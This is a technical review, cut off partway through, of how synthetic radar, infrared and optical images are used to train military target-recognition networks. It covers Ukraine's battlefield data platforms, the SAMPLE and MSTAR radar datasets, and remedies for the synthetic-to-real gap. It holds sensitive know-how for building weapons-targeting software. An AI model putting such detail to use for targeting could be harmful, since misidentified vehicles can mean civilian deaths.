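# Simulated and Synthetic Images for Training Military Target Recognition, and How Well They Transfer to Real Sensors

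## Why armed forces simulate training images and how the gap to real sensors is measured

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and identifies military objects in sensor data, such as a tank in a drone's video, a ship in a satellite radar image or a mine in a sonar record of the seabed. Modern versions use a neural network trained on thousands of images labelled with each object's location and type. Training adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. Armed forces have few labelled images of the objects they most want to recognise, so developers add synthetic images, which come from a simulator, a renderer or a generative model instead of a sensor.

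Researchers have run experiments with photographs, infrared, radar and sonar to test whether a network trained on computer-generated images still works on the output of a real sensor. Nearly all the public results concern research software and small test sets. Much less is public about the software inside fielded weapons, and the results for research software may not apply to it.

### What the software does and why examples are scarce

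Recognition starts with detection, which searches a large image for places that may hold a target, followed by classification, which decides what each one is. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, proposed in 1993 for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed image from echoes gathered as its antenna moves. A quick first pass discarded empty ground, a closer look separated likely targets from natural clutter, and a classifier named what remained. Many current networks do all of this in one step, but the distinction still matters when reading results because some experiments test only classification. In those experiments, the software only has to name an object already centred in a small cropped image, which is much easier than finding a vehicle in several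 square kilometres of countryside.

Labelled images are scarce partly because of secrecy. *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning* (Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2024), from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, reports that restricted access leaves developers short of historical data and of data on threats. An army also cannot photograph an opponent's newest launcher on a test range, as it can its own trucks. Images become outdated as crews repaint and upgrade their vehicles and commanders change how they use them, so a large collection from one mission may represent the next one badly.

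Training images also need to cover many combinations of conditions. Photographing one vehicle type from 36 headings and 4 heights, in 5 configurations (such as hatches open, turret turned or fuel drums fitted), on 10 kinds of ground and in 6 states of weather and light takes 43,200 pictures, even with only one of each combination. The next vehicle type needs as many again. The problem is worse for radar. Zhou and colleagues note that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes, so two radar images of the same tank may have less in common than two photographs would. Measured radar images also cost more to collect than optical ones, and labelling them usually takes an expert. MSTAR, the classic public collection, dates from the 1990s and holds 14,557 images of ten vehicle types. The largest set of vehicle images in the survey's list of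 radar classification data, ATRNet-STAR from 2026, holds 194,324 images of 40 types.

### Ukraine's combat footage

Real training images are no longer scarce in Ukraine. The country's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, describes a platform called Avengers Labs with 5 million annotated battlefield frames, most of them from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. A second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, offers visual and thermal images of aerial objects. Hubina (2026), in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom*, reported in June that more than 100 Ukrainian firms were using it.

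Foreign access to Ukraine's battlefield data has widened through 2026. Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany in April and signed an agreement with Britain in August (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Ukraine's AI training platform for drone technology (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). The most recent step is a letter of intent between Ukraine and Denmark, reported on 19 November (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*). Footage is also traded privately, and the American firm Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of it (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*).

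Peter Kant, who speaks for that firm, told RBC-Ukraine that the footage contains every weather condition and terrain type, along with scenarios "that a simulation can't replicate". He has a commercial interest in the footage, and his claim about terrain is too broad, since Ukraine has no jungle or coral islands. *The Combat Data Market*, from the newsletter ghostfleet (2026), also warns that the footage may not apply well to maritime terrain, jungle cover or Pacific geography. This is commentary, and no one has published a test of it, but it is very likely right.

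Antoniuk says the Avengers data comes from cameras and infrared sensors. The ministry's list of targets includes no ships or sea mines, and neither account mentions imaging radar or sonar. The 5 million frames of drone video are therefore little help to a navy that hunts mines or an air force that reads satellite radar.

Even where the footage does apply, it goes out of date. *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* (2026), from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, points out that Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their tanks, so software trained on older images may not recognise them. A developer of drones for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press, for *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026), that the difficulty lies in getting enough properly labelled and cleaned data, not in getting enough raw data. A colleague of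 his added that spotting a Shahed at long range and following a quadcopter at 200 metres need separate training. Access to the data is also restricted. Livingstone reports that Ukraine anonymises it and releases it with a delay, and that British firms must work inside a secure perimeter from which they cannot download it.

Approved developers now have plenty of real drone video of the equipment and terrain in this war, so scarcity is no longer a reason to simulate it. The old reasons for simulating still hold for radar, sonar, ships, mines, other landscapes and other countries' equipment.

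### Four ways to make an image

A physics simulation uses a geometric model of an object and the properties of its materials to compute how radar waves, sound or heat would leave it, then forms an image much as the real sensor would. Heslinga and colleagues used finite-element modelling for sonar. This method divides an object into small pieces and calculates how they vibrate when sound strikes them. Such simulations require specialists and a great deal of computing time.

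To render training images, a developer places a 3D model of a vehicle in a virtual scene and photographs it with a virtual camera, using a graphics program such as Blender or a game engine such as Unreal Engine. Once the models exist, making more images takes little effort, and the program can label them automatically because the vehicle's exact position is already specified. However, rendered surfaces tend to be too uniform. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from TNO and its Swedish counterpart FOI, cites evidence that synthetic images vary less than real ones in their finest detail, probably because they draw on a limited stock of textures.

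A developer can also keep the real background and simulate only the object. The TNO sonar team inserted computed echoes of munitions into recordings of an actual seabed. This avoids simulating mud, rocks and noise, which are hard to get right. But the inserted object may differ from its surroundings in sharpness or noise, and the network may learn to detect that difference instead of the object.

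The most direct method is to use a generative model, now usually a diffusion model, which learns from a very large number of existing images and produces a new picture from a text description or another picture. Hofmeijer and colleagues distinguish three uses: generating a whole scene, painting an object into an existing one (inpainting), and translating an image from one kind to another, such as from daylight to infrared. None of these needs a detailed 3D model of the vehicle, but the process also doesn't calculate the vehicle's true shape or the sensor's response. A picture can therefore look convincing and still be wrong in the details that distinguish one armoured carrier from another.

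Developers combine these methods. Some render infrared scenes using a game engine and a physical model of heat, and others pass rendered images through a generative model to make them look more like photographs.

### Accuracy, mAP and mAP50

The usual score for pure classification is accuracy, the share of test images the software labels correctly. With ten equally common vehicle types, random guessing gives an accuracy of about 10 per cent.

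Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which combines how well a detector finds objects, places boxes around them and names them. They don't use accuracy because nobody can count all the places where a detector correctly drew no box. mAP depends on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted box and the true box, divided by the total area the two cover. Shifting a square box sideways by a fifth of its width, or two pixels for a distant tank ten pixels across, lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.67.

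Suppose a test set contains four tanks, A to D, and a detector returns four boxes. The table lists the boxes in order of the detector's confidence.

| Box | What it covers | IoU | Correct at threshold 0.50 | Correct at threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tank A | 0.92 | yes | yes |
| 2 | Tank B | 0.62 | yes | no |
| 3 | A shed | 0 | no | no |
| 4 | Tank C | 0.82 | yes | yes |

Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of tanks found so far. At an overlap threshold of 0.50, the detector finds tanks A and B with no false alarm, so precision is 1 for each. It finds tank C only after wrongly boxing the shed, when three of its four boxes are correct, so precision is 0.75. It never finds tank D, which counts as 0. Average precision is the mean over the four tanks: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. With several classes, the researcher averages this figure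 across them. The result at this single, lenient threshold is called mAP50, which is 69 here on a scale of 0 to 100.

The stricter score, plain mAP, repeats the calculation at ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and averages the results. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Low-Shot Object Detection* (2021) associates mAP with MS COCO and mAP50 with PASCAL VOC, two public collections of everyday photographs. In the example, box 2 stops counting at 0.65, box 4 at 0.85 and box 1 at 0.95. Average precision falls from 0.69 to 0.38, then to 0.25 and then to 0, and the average over all ten thresholds is 0.41. The same four boxes therefore give an mAP50 of 69 and an mAP of 41. Comparing one team's mAP50 with another team's mAP is an easy mistake to make.

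Neither score shows how many false alarms a user would face at the setting in use. Reports from the field can give even less information. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that its system, which processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, detects 70 per cent of enemy targets. This is a rare and useful recall figure for fielded software, but the ministry gives no count of false alarms.

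### Two measurements of the gap

The synthetic-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a model trained on synthetic images is applied to real ones. Some researchers use "reality gap" to mean the difference between the two sets of images, and Heslinga and colleagues list several statistics for measuring it. The two gaps are related, but a network's performance may be unaffected by differences that are obvious to a person and affected by ones that nobody can see.

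Even when researchers define the gap as a loss of performance, they commonly measure it in two ways. The drop between tests is the difference between a model's score on a synthetic test and its score on a real test, after training on synthetic images. The shortfall against real training is the difference between the scores of two models on the same real test, where one model was trained on synthetic images and the other on real images. Two invented projects show how much the two measurements can differ.

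| | Project 1 | Project 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-trained model, synthetic test | 95 | 72 |
| Synthetic-trained model, real test | 70 | 70 |
| Real-trained model, same real test | 74 | 90 |
| Drop between tests | 25 | 2 |
| Shortfall against real training | 4 | 20 |

The drop in a model's score from the simulated test to the real one can be misleading on its own. In project 1 the score drops by 25 points, but a model trained on real images does barely better on the real test. It is therefore more likely that the real test is hard for any model, perhaps because it contains many distant and half-hidden vehicles, than that the simulation failed. In project 2 the model scores almost the same on both tests, but on the real test it scores 20 points lower than a model trained on real images.

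The shortfall is the better measurement for deciding whether to train on simulated images, but it has weaknesses. It depends on how many real images the comparison model was trained on, and a model trained on only 50 photographs is easy to beat. It also requires real training images, which a developer who turns to simulation lacks. Published experiments therefore tend to use objects of which somebody already has real images. Applying their results to an enemy vehicle that nobody has photographed is an extrapolation.

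The drop in performance between tests on simulated images and tests on real ones measures how much a good result in simulation overstates performance in the field. This matters most when developers use simulated images for testing as well as training.

### What theory can promise

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what a low error on one kind of data implies about error on another. Their result covers yes-or-no classification, such as "target" or "no target". Write *S* for the source of the training data (here the simulator) and *T* for the kind of data the model will meet (the real sensor). For any model *h* in the family that the developer is choosing from,

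$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) \;+\; \lambda$$

The left side is the model's error rate on real images, which is what the developer cares about. The first term on the right is its error rate on simulated images, which anyone with the simulator can measure and reduce.

The second term is half a distance between the simulated and real data. This term equals the largest difference, across all pairs of models in the family, between how often two models disagree on simulated images and how often they disagree on real ones. If two models agree on every simulated image but disagree on real ones, the developer cannot use the simulation to choose between them.

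The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest total error that any single model can achieve when its error on simulated images is added to its error on real ones. If a simulated target looks like a real harmless truck, any model that correctly identifies the target in simulation will mistake the real truck for a target, so λ is large.

To prove the bound, let *h\** be the best joint model. On real images, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on real images exceeds their rate on simulated images by at most half the distance. On simulated images, two models can disagree about a yes-or-no question only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

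If the simulated error is 2 per cent, half the distance is 30 points and λ is 5 points, the bound allows a real error of up to 37 per cent. Further training in the simulator can remove at most 2 of those points, so a low error on simulated data does not by itself guarantee a low error on real images. For example, a network might identify tanks by an unnaturally clean edge around every pasted vehicle. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a property of the object. In simulation, this network may make no errors and score the same as one that has learned the shape of the hull, but real images lack the clean edge it relies on.

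Developers can estimate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell simulated images from real ones. The fewer mistakes it makes, the larger the distance. The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty of estimating from a limited sample. Developers cannot estimate λ this way, because it requires labelled real images. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that the general form of such bounds includes a term of this kind that cannot be estimated.

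The bound is only an upper limit on the real error, and it is often too loose to be useful. If the sorting classifier separates simulated from real images without a mistake, half the distance equals 1, and the upper limit is 100 per cent. A model may still do well on real images in that case, so the theorem does not show that simulated training must fail. It also does not cover drawing boxes around targets. Developers therefore have to test a model on real images to find out how well it works on them.

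Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a weighted mixture of simulated images and a few labelled real ones, with weight α on the real error and 1 − α on the simulated error. The penalty for the mismatch then shrinks to (1 − α) times the sum of the last two terms. As α rises, the simulator's faults matter less, but the model depends more on a small real sample that may be unrepresentative. The best weight depends on how many images of each kind there are and how much the two kinds differ. Such mixing is a form of domain adaptation, which means adjusting a model trained on one kind of data with some data, labelled or not, from the kind it will be used on.

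### Fidelity and variation

A team that builds a simulator can work to improve its fidelity or its variation. Fidelity is how closely the simulated data match what the real sensor would record. It differs from detail, because even an abstract model can have high fidelity if it behaves realistically, as Heslinga and colleagues observe. Variation is how widely the simulated data range over viewpoint, background, lighting, object configuration and sensor settings.

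Realism and variety compete for money and computing time, although a perfect copy of reality would provide both. A radar simulation that traces every reflection may take so long that the team has time for only a few viewing angles. Adding variety also takes work, and the amount depends on what is changed. Turning a vehicle to a new heading takes almost no effort, while modelling another camouflage scheme can take an artist days.

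Domain randomization takes variation to the extreme. Developers vary the simulated conditions widely, even unrealistically, so that real conditions fall within the training range. For example, a simulated tank may have purple stripes and be lit by three suns. Such images are easy to tell from real ones, so randomization can increase the distance in the Ben-David bound and still improve transfer. If colour and lighting change at random between images, they no longer predict the label, and the model has to learn from more stable features, such as shape.

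Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies found added variation more effective than added realism for transferring a detector to real images. They also warn that wider coverage does not guarantee successful transfer, because developers cannot foresee every condition the software will meet. The finding may not hold for every sensor. A photograph of a tank in the wrong colours still shows the tank's outline. In a radar image, where a slight change of angle can rearrange the brightest points, an error in the computed echoes may remove the pattern that identifies the vehicle, and varying the background would not restore it.

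## The US Air Force's matched radar images

Much of the public research on training radar recognition with synthetic images uses SAMPLE, a dataset that the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) released in 2019. SAMPLE pairs each real image of a vehicle, which radar researchers call "measured", with a synthetic image of the same vehicle from the same angle. These pairs let researchers isolate the effect of simulation on a network's accuracy.

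### How a vehicle appears on radar

An aircraft carrying SAR sends out a series of pulses as it flies past a vehicle. The delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. A computer can separate reflectors at the same distance by combining echoes from along the flight path, because each reflector's distance changes differently as the aircraft moves. The images in SAMPLE measure 128 by 128 pixels and resolve details about 30 cm apart, so a seven-metre tank spans only about 23 such details along its length.

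The radar's wavelength is about 3 cm. Most of a vehicle's metal surfaces are smooth at that scale and act like mirrors. A flat armour plate reflects the pulse away from the aircraft unless the plate faces it, while a corner, such as where a hatch meets the deck, reflects the pulse back toward the aircraft. The vehicle therefore appears as scattered bright points with little between them. In *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, Kreucher contrasts this with photographs, where surfaces reflect light roughly equally in all directions. He adds that the pixel values of radar images typically span four or five powers of ten.

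The vehicle blocks the radar pulses from reaching the ground directly behind it, leaving a dark shadow whose outline depends on the height and shape of the hull and turret. The surrounding ground returns weaker echoes, called clutter. The clutter has a grainy look, called speckle, because every 30 cm patch contains many pebbles and blades of grass, whose echoes reinforce one another in some patches and cancel in others.

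The same interference explains why a small turn can change a vehicle's appearance so much. Suppose two equally strong reflectors sit 20 cm apart, side by side as seen from the radar and too close for it to separate. Their echoes arrive in step and produce one bright point. If the vehicle turns by an angle θ, one reflector moves 20 sin θ cm farther away than the other, and its echo travels that extra distance twice. The echoes cancel when the extra path equals half a wavelength, or 1.5 cm:

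$$2 \times 20 \times \sin\theta = 1.5, \qquad \theta \approx 2.1^\circ$$

A turn of about two degrees can thus make a bright point disappear, which makes recognition harder when the training images leave gaps between headings. In *Novel view synthesis with compressed sensing as data augmentation for SAR ATR*, Banas, Hill and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images of ten vehicle types at only 50 headings each, in clusters with gaps between them. The network correctly identified only 47.7 per cent of measured images.

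### How to compute a synthetic image

The simulation program starts with a 3D model of the vehicle and the reflectivity of its surfaces. Using a method called shooting and bouncing rays, it fires a dense grid of rays at the model from the radar's direction, follows each ray as it bounces from surface to surface, and adds up the signal that returns. It repeats the calculation across the frequencies in the pulse and the radar's positions along the flight path. This produces the same kind of raw data as a real radar, and image-formation software turns that data into a picture.

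Ray tracing treats radar waves as if they travelled in straight lines. This works well for surfaces much larger than 3 cm but less well for handrails, antennas and sharp edges. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* states that a full solution of the wave equations would be more accurate but would take an impractical amount of computing. It also notes that the simulated ground is flat and evenly rough, with no rocks or plants, and that the simulated vehicles have no dents or dirt. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2024) compared the dataset's synthetic and measured images and found weaker speckle in the synthetic ground.

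### MSTAR and SAMPLE

The measured half of SAMPLE comes from the 1990s MSTAR collection, a project of the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. An airborne radar recorded vehicles from nearly every heading and at several elevations (the radar's angle above the horizon, as seen from the vehicle). The ten types in the standard public release are mostly Soviet designs, such as the T-72 tank and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, but also include a Caterpillar bulldozer. SAMPLE has five of those types and adds five American ones, including the M1 and M60 tanks.

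The SAMPLE team started with 3D models left over from the MSTAR programme, corrected their errors and rejected those that lacked detail or major parts. For each vehicle type, they chose one vehicle, identified by its serial number. They used photographs and written records from the original collection to set the model's doors, hatches and equipment as they were on the day of the measurements. This took a lot of time, but it makes the results much easier to interpret. If a hatch were open in the measured image and closed in the synthetic one, it would be unclear whether a recognition error came from the hatch or from the physics of the simulation.

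The public part of SAMPLE contains 1,345 pairs. In the usual test, researchers train a network on 806 synthetic images at elevations of 14 to 16 degrees and test it on 539 measured images at 17 degrees. The training set has 43 images of the BTR-70 troop carrier but 116 each of several other types. Both sets cover only headings from 10 to 80 degrees, less than a fifth of the full circle.

### What happens as the measured images run out

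In the reference experiment on this test, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021, *Bridging a gap in SAR-ATR*) varied the share of measured images in the training data and tested a standard network on measured images each time.

| Measured share of training data | Accuracy on measured test images |
|---|---|
| A tenth or more | above 90% |
| A twentieth | about 85% |
| None | about 50% |

A twentieth of the 806 images is 40, or four per vehicle type. Removing those last 40 lowers accuracy by about 35 points, far more than removing the hundreds before them. An army should therefore try hard to obtain radar images of an opponent's vehicle, even if it can get only a few.

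However, the measured images in this experiment are unusually helpful because they show the same individual vehicles as the test images and were recorded in the same collection. A network can learn about the vehicle, the real ground and the real radar's noise from four of them. It would probably learn less from four images of an enemy launcher taken with another radar in another country.

*Advancing SAR Target Recognition through Self-supervised Learning*, a research poster by Siam and Noor, is less favourable to the same kind of mixture, citing the original SAMPLE work as finding that performance declines once synthetic images exceed 60 per cent of the training data. The two findings are compatible, since a network's accuracy can start to fall at that point and still be above 90 per cent when synthetic images make up nine-tenths of the data.

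### Remedies that use no measured training images

Inkawhich and colleagues then tried to raise the score of networks trained only on synthetic images. Their most effective single step was adding random noise to every pixel of the training images. A network trained on clean synthetic images can rely on faint details, such as the texture of the simulated ground, that differ in measured images. Noise hides those details but leaves the strongest reflections and larger shapes visible, so the network has to use these instead.

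They also rotated the training images. A rotation of a few degrees imitates small errors in a vehicle's recorded heading. Larger rotations make little sense for radar. Kreucher explains that the echoes depend on the direction of the beam, so a rotated image doesn't show what the radar would have recorded if the vehicle had turned.

Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each training step. Because any unit may be off, the network has to base its decision on several cues, and some of those may still work on measured images.

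Another group of remedies changes the loss function, the penalty that training is designed to minimise. The ordinary penalty keeps pushing the network towards complete certainty even after it classifies every training image correctly, and relying on a quirk of the simulator may be the easiest way for it to become more certain. Label smoothing reduces this pressure by setting a target below complete certainty. With ten vehicle types, the target might be 91 per cent confidence in the correct type and 1 per cent in each of the others.

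Finally, Inkawhich and colleagues used an ensemble, averaging the answers of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Averaging cancels only the mistakes that the networks don't share. With their remedies combined, they reached over 95 per cent accuracy with no measured images in the training set.

### Later results on the same test

Noise alone has given very uneven results since then. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, a team from the US Navy, AFRL and a contractor, repeated that part of the experiment with a different network in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). Accuracy was between 11 and 26 per cent without noise and between 73 and 92 per cent with it. The best noise level was high enough to make the vehicle hard for a person to make out.

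The spread from 73 to 92 matters as much as the improvement. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 copies of the network that differed only in their random starting weights. A developer with no measured images cannot tell whether a given copy is one of the more accurate ones. The team used no measured images for training, but it followed Inkawhich and colleagues in choosing the noise level by checking accuracy on the measured images at 17 degrees, which a developer without measured images could not do either.

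Kim and colleagues, who work at South Korean universities and the defence company LIG Nex1, tested eight networks. Their own method, a form of domain randomization, fits three bell curves to the distribution of brightness in each synthetic image, two for the ground and shadow and one for the vehicle. It then shifts and stretches the two background curves at random, leaves the vehicle's curve unchanged, and adds noise. The table gives the average accuracy they report, in per cent, for four of the networks after training only on synthetic images.

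| Network | Unaltered images | Noise only | Randomized background and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 52 | 62 | 95 |
| ResNet50 | 36 | 56 | 93 |
| AConvNet (designed for radar) | 56 | 86 | 91 |
| AM-CNN (designed for radar) | 79 | 80 | 94 |

The first column ranges from 36 to 79 on identical data, so the synthetic-to-real gap depends on the network and on how the developer prepares the images, as well as on the simulator. Kreucher found the same when he trained more than thirty networks on SAMPLE with six kinds of preparation. Simple rescaling, which is normal for photographs, usually did worse than methods that limit extreme brightness values, such as keeping only the 400 brightest pixels and reducing them to six levels. Without such methods, a few very bright pixels dominate the training.

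Varying the background cannot correct wrongly computed echoes, but it works well on SAMPLE because the simulated vehicles were matched to the real ones so carefully that most of the echoes are roughly right. Much of the remaining difference between the simulated and real images is in the ground. Varying the background can't be expected to help as much when the simulated vehicles have the wrong hatches open.

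*IRASNet* (2024) reports 97.4 per cent, the best score here for purely synthetic training. Its network learns from outlines of each vehicle and its shadow, taken only from the synthetic images, and suppresses the background within its internal layers. An ordinary ResNet18 trained on the same altered images scored 96.3 per cent. The special design thus adds about one point, or six of the 539 test images, and the altered images account for most of the success. Methods that erase the background from the picture itself did much worse, at 72 to 80 per cent.

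A network trained only on SAMPLE's measured images does slightly better. Siam and Noor report 99.63 per cent for such a network, which is what 537 correct answers out of 539 would give. That is about two points above the best network trained on synthetic images. So small a gap is remarkable for simulation, but researchers have been refining their methods against these same 539 images for years, which may account for some of the last few points.

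### Vehicles outside the training set

All these scores assume that every vehicle in the test belongs to one of the ten known types. An ordinary classifier can only assign one of those types, so it will label a farm tractor as a tank or a troop carrier. In targeting, mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one is a more serious error than confusing two kinds of enemy armour, which may both be legitimate targets.

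Such errors add up quickly. In an example with invented numbers, a radar surveys 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are targets of a known type and 980 are something else. The software detects 19 of the targets and rejects 90 per cent of the other vehicles, but it reports the remaining 98 as targets, so about five out of six alarms are false. Raising its accuracy among the ten known types from 95 to 99 per cent would not remove any of those 98 false alarms.

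Inkawhich and colleagues therefore also tested how well their synthetic-trained networks recognised that a measured image showed an "out-of-library" object, of a type absent from the networks' training. The networks were nearly 10 per cent more effective at this than baseline methods. It is encouraging that the same training improved both abilities, but this gain is much smaller than the jump from 50 to 95 per cent in naming known vehicles.

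AFRL researchers have since made the problem a standard part of testing. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, 2023) added the remaining MSTAR vehicles to the dataset so that others could test for unknown objects and for variants of known ones. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) used this larger set, called SAMPLE+. The networks had to identify ten target types. Three other types appeared in training only as examples to reject, and the rest appeared only in the test.

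Their training method makes a network respond strongly to targets and weakly to everything else, and the software rejects any image that produces a response below a threshold. The researchers measured how well this separates targets from unknown vehicles using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown vehicle produces a weaker response than a randomly chosen target. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

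| Training data | Networks | Accuracy among the ten targets | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 1 | 43% | 0.82 |
| Synthetic only | 25 | 35% | 0.80 |
| Synthetic and 250 measured images | 1 | 86% | 0.91 |
| Synthetic and 250 measured images | 25 | 92% | 0.95 |

When trained only on synthetic images, the software rated an unknown vehicle as more like a target than a real target in about one comparison in five. Combining 25 networks made this slightly worse, probably because they had all learned the same errors from the same synthetic images. The ensemble did help once 250 measured images were added to the training set. This best combination named 92 per cent of targets correctly, but its overall accuracy fell to 74 per cent when it also had to reject unknown vehicles, because it still mistook many of them for two of the target types.

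Rainey and colleagues tested whether a common outlier-detection method could show when a network was likely to be wrong. The method flags an image when the network's internal description of it lies far from those of the training images. For four networks trained with noise, it flagged between 48 and 92 per cent of the clean synthetic images, yet the networks named over 90 per cent of those images correctly. It flagged only 16 to 32 per cent of the measured images, on which the networks did worse. The team concluded that this kind of outlier detection is not a good substitute for measuring accuracy.

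### How much measured data simulation can replace

Developers who have some measured images can train a network on synthetic ones first. In *Improving SAR ATR Using Synthetic Data via Transfer Learning*, Raeker, Hill and colleagues trained a network on 1,440 synthetic images of each MSTAR vehicle, then continued training with various amounts of measured data. A network trained this way with a tenth of the measured images did as well as one trained on a fifth of the measured images and no synthetic ones. Across their tests, synthetic data replaced over half of the measured data without loss of accuracy.

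Adding synthetic images can bring a larger gain when there are very few measured images. In one experiment with five vehicle types, training on SAMPLE's synthetic images alone gave 64.4 per cent accuracy, and training on about 45 measured images alone gave 77.2 per cent. Training on one set and then the other gave 90.6 per cent.

Most of this benefit depends on simulating the same vehicles the network must later recognise. When the synthetic images showed five types and the measured images showed five others, the first stage of training, on synthetic images, helped only slightly. A network learns something general about radar images from any simulation, but synthetic images of a T-72 do little to help it recognise a different vehicle.

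### Why the usual tests are too easy

The traditional MSTAR test trains a network on measured images at 17 degrees of elevation and tests it on measured images at 15 degrees. Banas and colleagues, at the contractor KBR and its partner Signature Research, warn that the two sets are so similar that the test gives an "overly optimistic" result. Raeker and colleagues, from the same firms, explain that both sets come from one collection with the same physical vehicles, so the ground matches as well as the targets. A network can therefore score well partly by recognising the background.

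This similarity also makes each measured training image look more valuable than it would be in the field, so comparisons with synthetic data may understate what simulation can contribute. When Raeker and colleagues trained instead on SAMPLE's measured images, which match the MSTAR test set less closely, accuracy levelled off at about 85 per cent. In this setup, training on synthetic images beforehand improved the results even when plenty of measured images were available.

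SAMPLE has the opposite bias and makes simulation look better than it would be in practice. *IRASNet* points out that SAMPLE's backgrounds, like those of the MSTAR vehicle images, contain only clean ground, without the trees and tree shadows that surround vehicles in reality. Kim and colleagues tried to correct for this by pasting the measured vehicles onto other MSTAR landscapes, and their randomized ResNet18 still scored 93 per cent. That is reassuring about the background, but a pasted vehicle has no branches over it and no echoes bouncing between its hull and a nearby wall.

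In a harder test of viewing angle, Rainey and colleagues took their 50 noise-trained networks, which had learned from synthetic images at elevations below 16.5 degrees, and tested them on measured images of two familiar vehicle types at 30 degrees. Average accuracy was 54 per cent, and individual networks ranged from 11 to 96 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 114 test images, but the range is far too wide to be explained by the small sample.

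SAMPLE favours simulated training data most in its choice of vehicles. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) criticises it for including no variants of any vehicle type and for matching each 3D model to detailed records of the exact vehicle in the test. In an operation, the vehicle may differ a good deal from the model. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) makes the same criticism. In *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures*, Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues (2025) have begun to study the effect of a faulty model by randomly displacing the corner points of its surfaces. They used SLICY, a test object built from simple radar reflectors, which has none of the hatches and loose equipment that make a real vehicle hard to model. When French researchers tested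 methods like those of Inkawhich and colleagues on real vehicles not matched to the simulation, accuracy fell to 66 per cent.

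## French radar simulators tested on vehicles they were not matched to

Scalian DS, a company in Rennes, develops radar simulators for the DGA, the French defence procurement agency. Its researchers study how to recognise a vehicle when nobody has detailed records of it, a problem that SAMPLE avoids. They download 3D models from the internet, make no attempt to match them to the vehicles in the test, and train networks only on the resulting simulated images. These networks correctly named the vehicle in about 75 per cent of the measured MSTAR images in 2022, and in almost 88 per cent by 2025.

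### How accuracy on SAMPLE fell to 66 per cent

In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) object to SAMPLE's matched 3D models and to its narrow range of headings, which leaves out views from directly ahead, behind and the side. Those views may be the hardest to recognise. They also object that SAMPLE's makers shifted each measured image so that the vehicle sits exactly where it does in the synthetic twin. A radar operator could not do this, because choosing the right twin requires knowing what the vehicle is. Such matching helps SAMPLE isolate the effect of simulation, but it makes high scores a poor predictor of performance in the field.

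The French researchers kept SAMPLE's synthetic training images but changed its measured test images. They used the original measured images, without the shifts, and added MSTAR images of other T-72 tanks and BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles, whose equipment, such as side skirts, differs from that of the modelled ones. The range of headings stayed the same. They then trained networks with the remedies that Inkawhich and colleagues had tested, and the best combination scored 49 per cent. When they also shifted the training images at random by up to five pixels in each direction, the best score rose to 66 per cent.

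The team's later papers compare this 66 per cent with the original 95 per cent, which exaggerates the fall because the 95 came from ensembles and the 66 is an average over single networks. Single networks trained with the same remedies had scored 89.5 per cent on the unmodified test, so the loss is about 23 points.

The unfamiliar tanks and infantry vehicles probably don't explain all of that loss. The researchers counted about three-quarters of the data as matching SAMPLE's 3D models. If the networks had kept their old accuracy on those images and misidentified all the others, they would have scored 67 per cent. They presumably identified some of the unfamiliar vehicles correctly, so they must have become worse at the familiar ones too, most likely because the vehicles no longer lined up.

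### Training on 3D models from the internet

For a harder test, Camus and colleagues built their own synthetic training set. They simulated one off-the-shelf 3D model of each of the ten MSTAR vehicles at every half degree of heading and at elevations of 16, 17 and 18 degrees, producing 21,600 images. They tested on the 3,203 measured MSTAR images taken at 15 degrees elevation, which cover all headings and include three different T-72s and three different BMP-2s.

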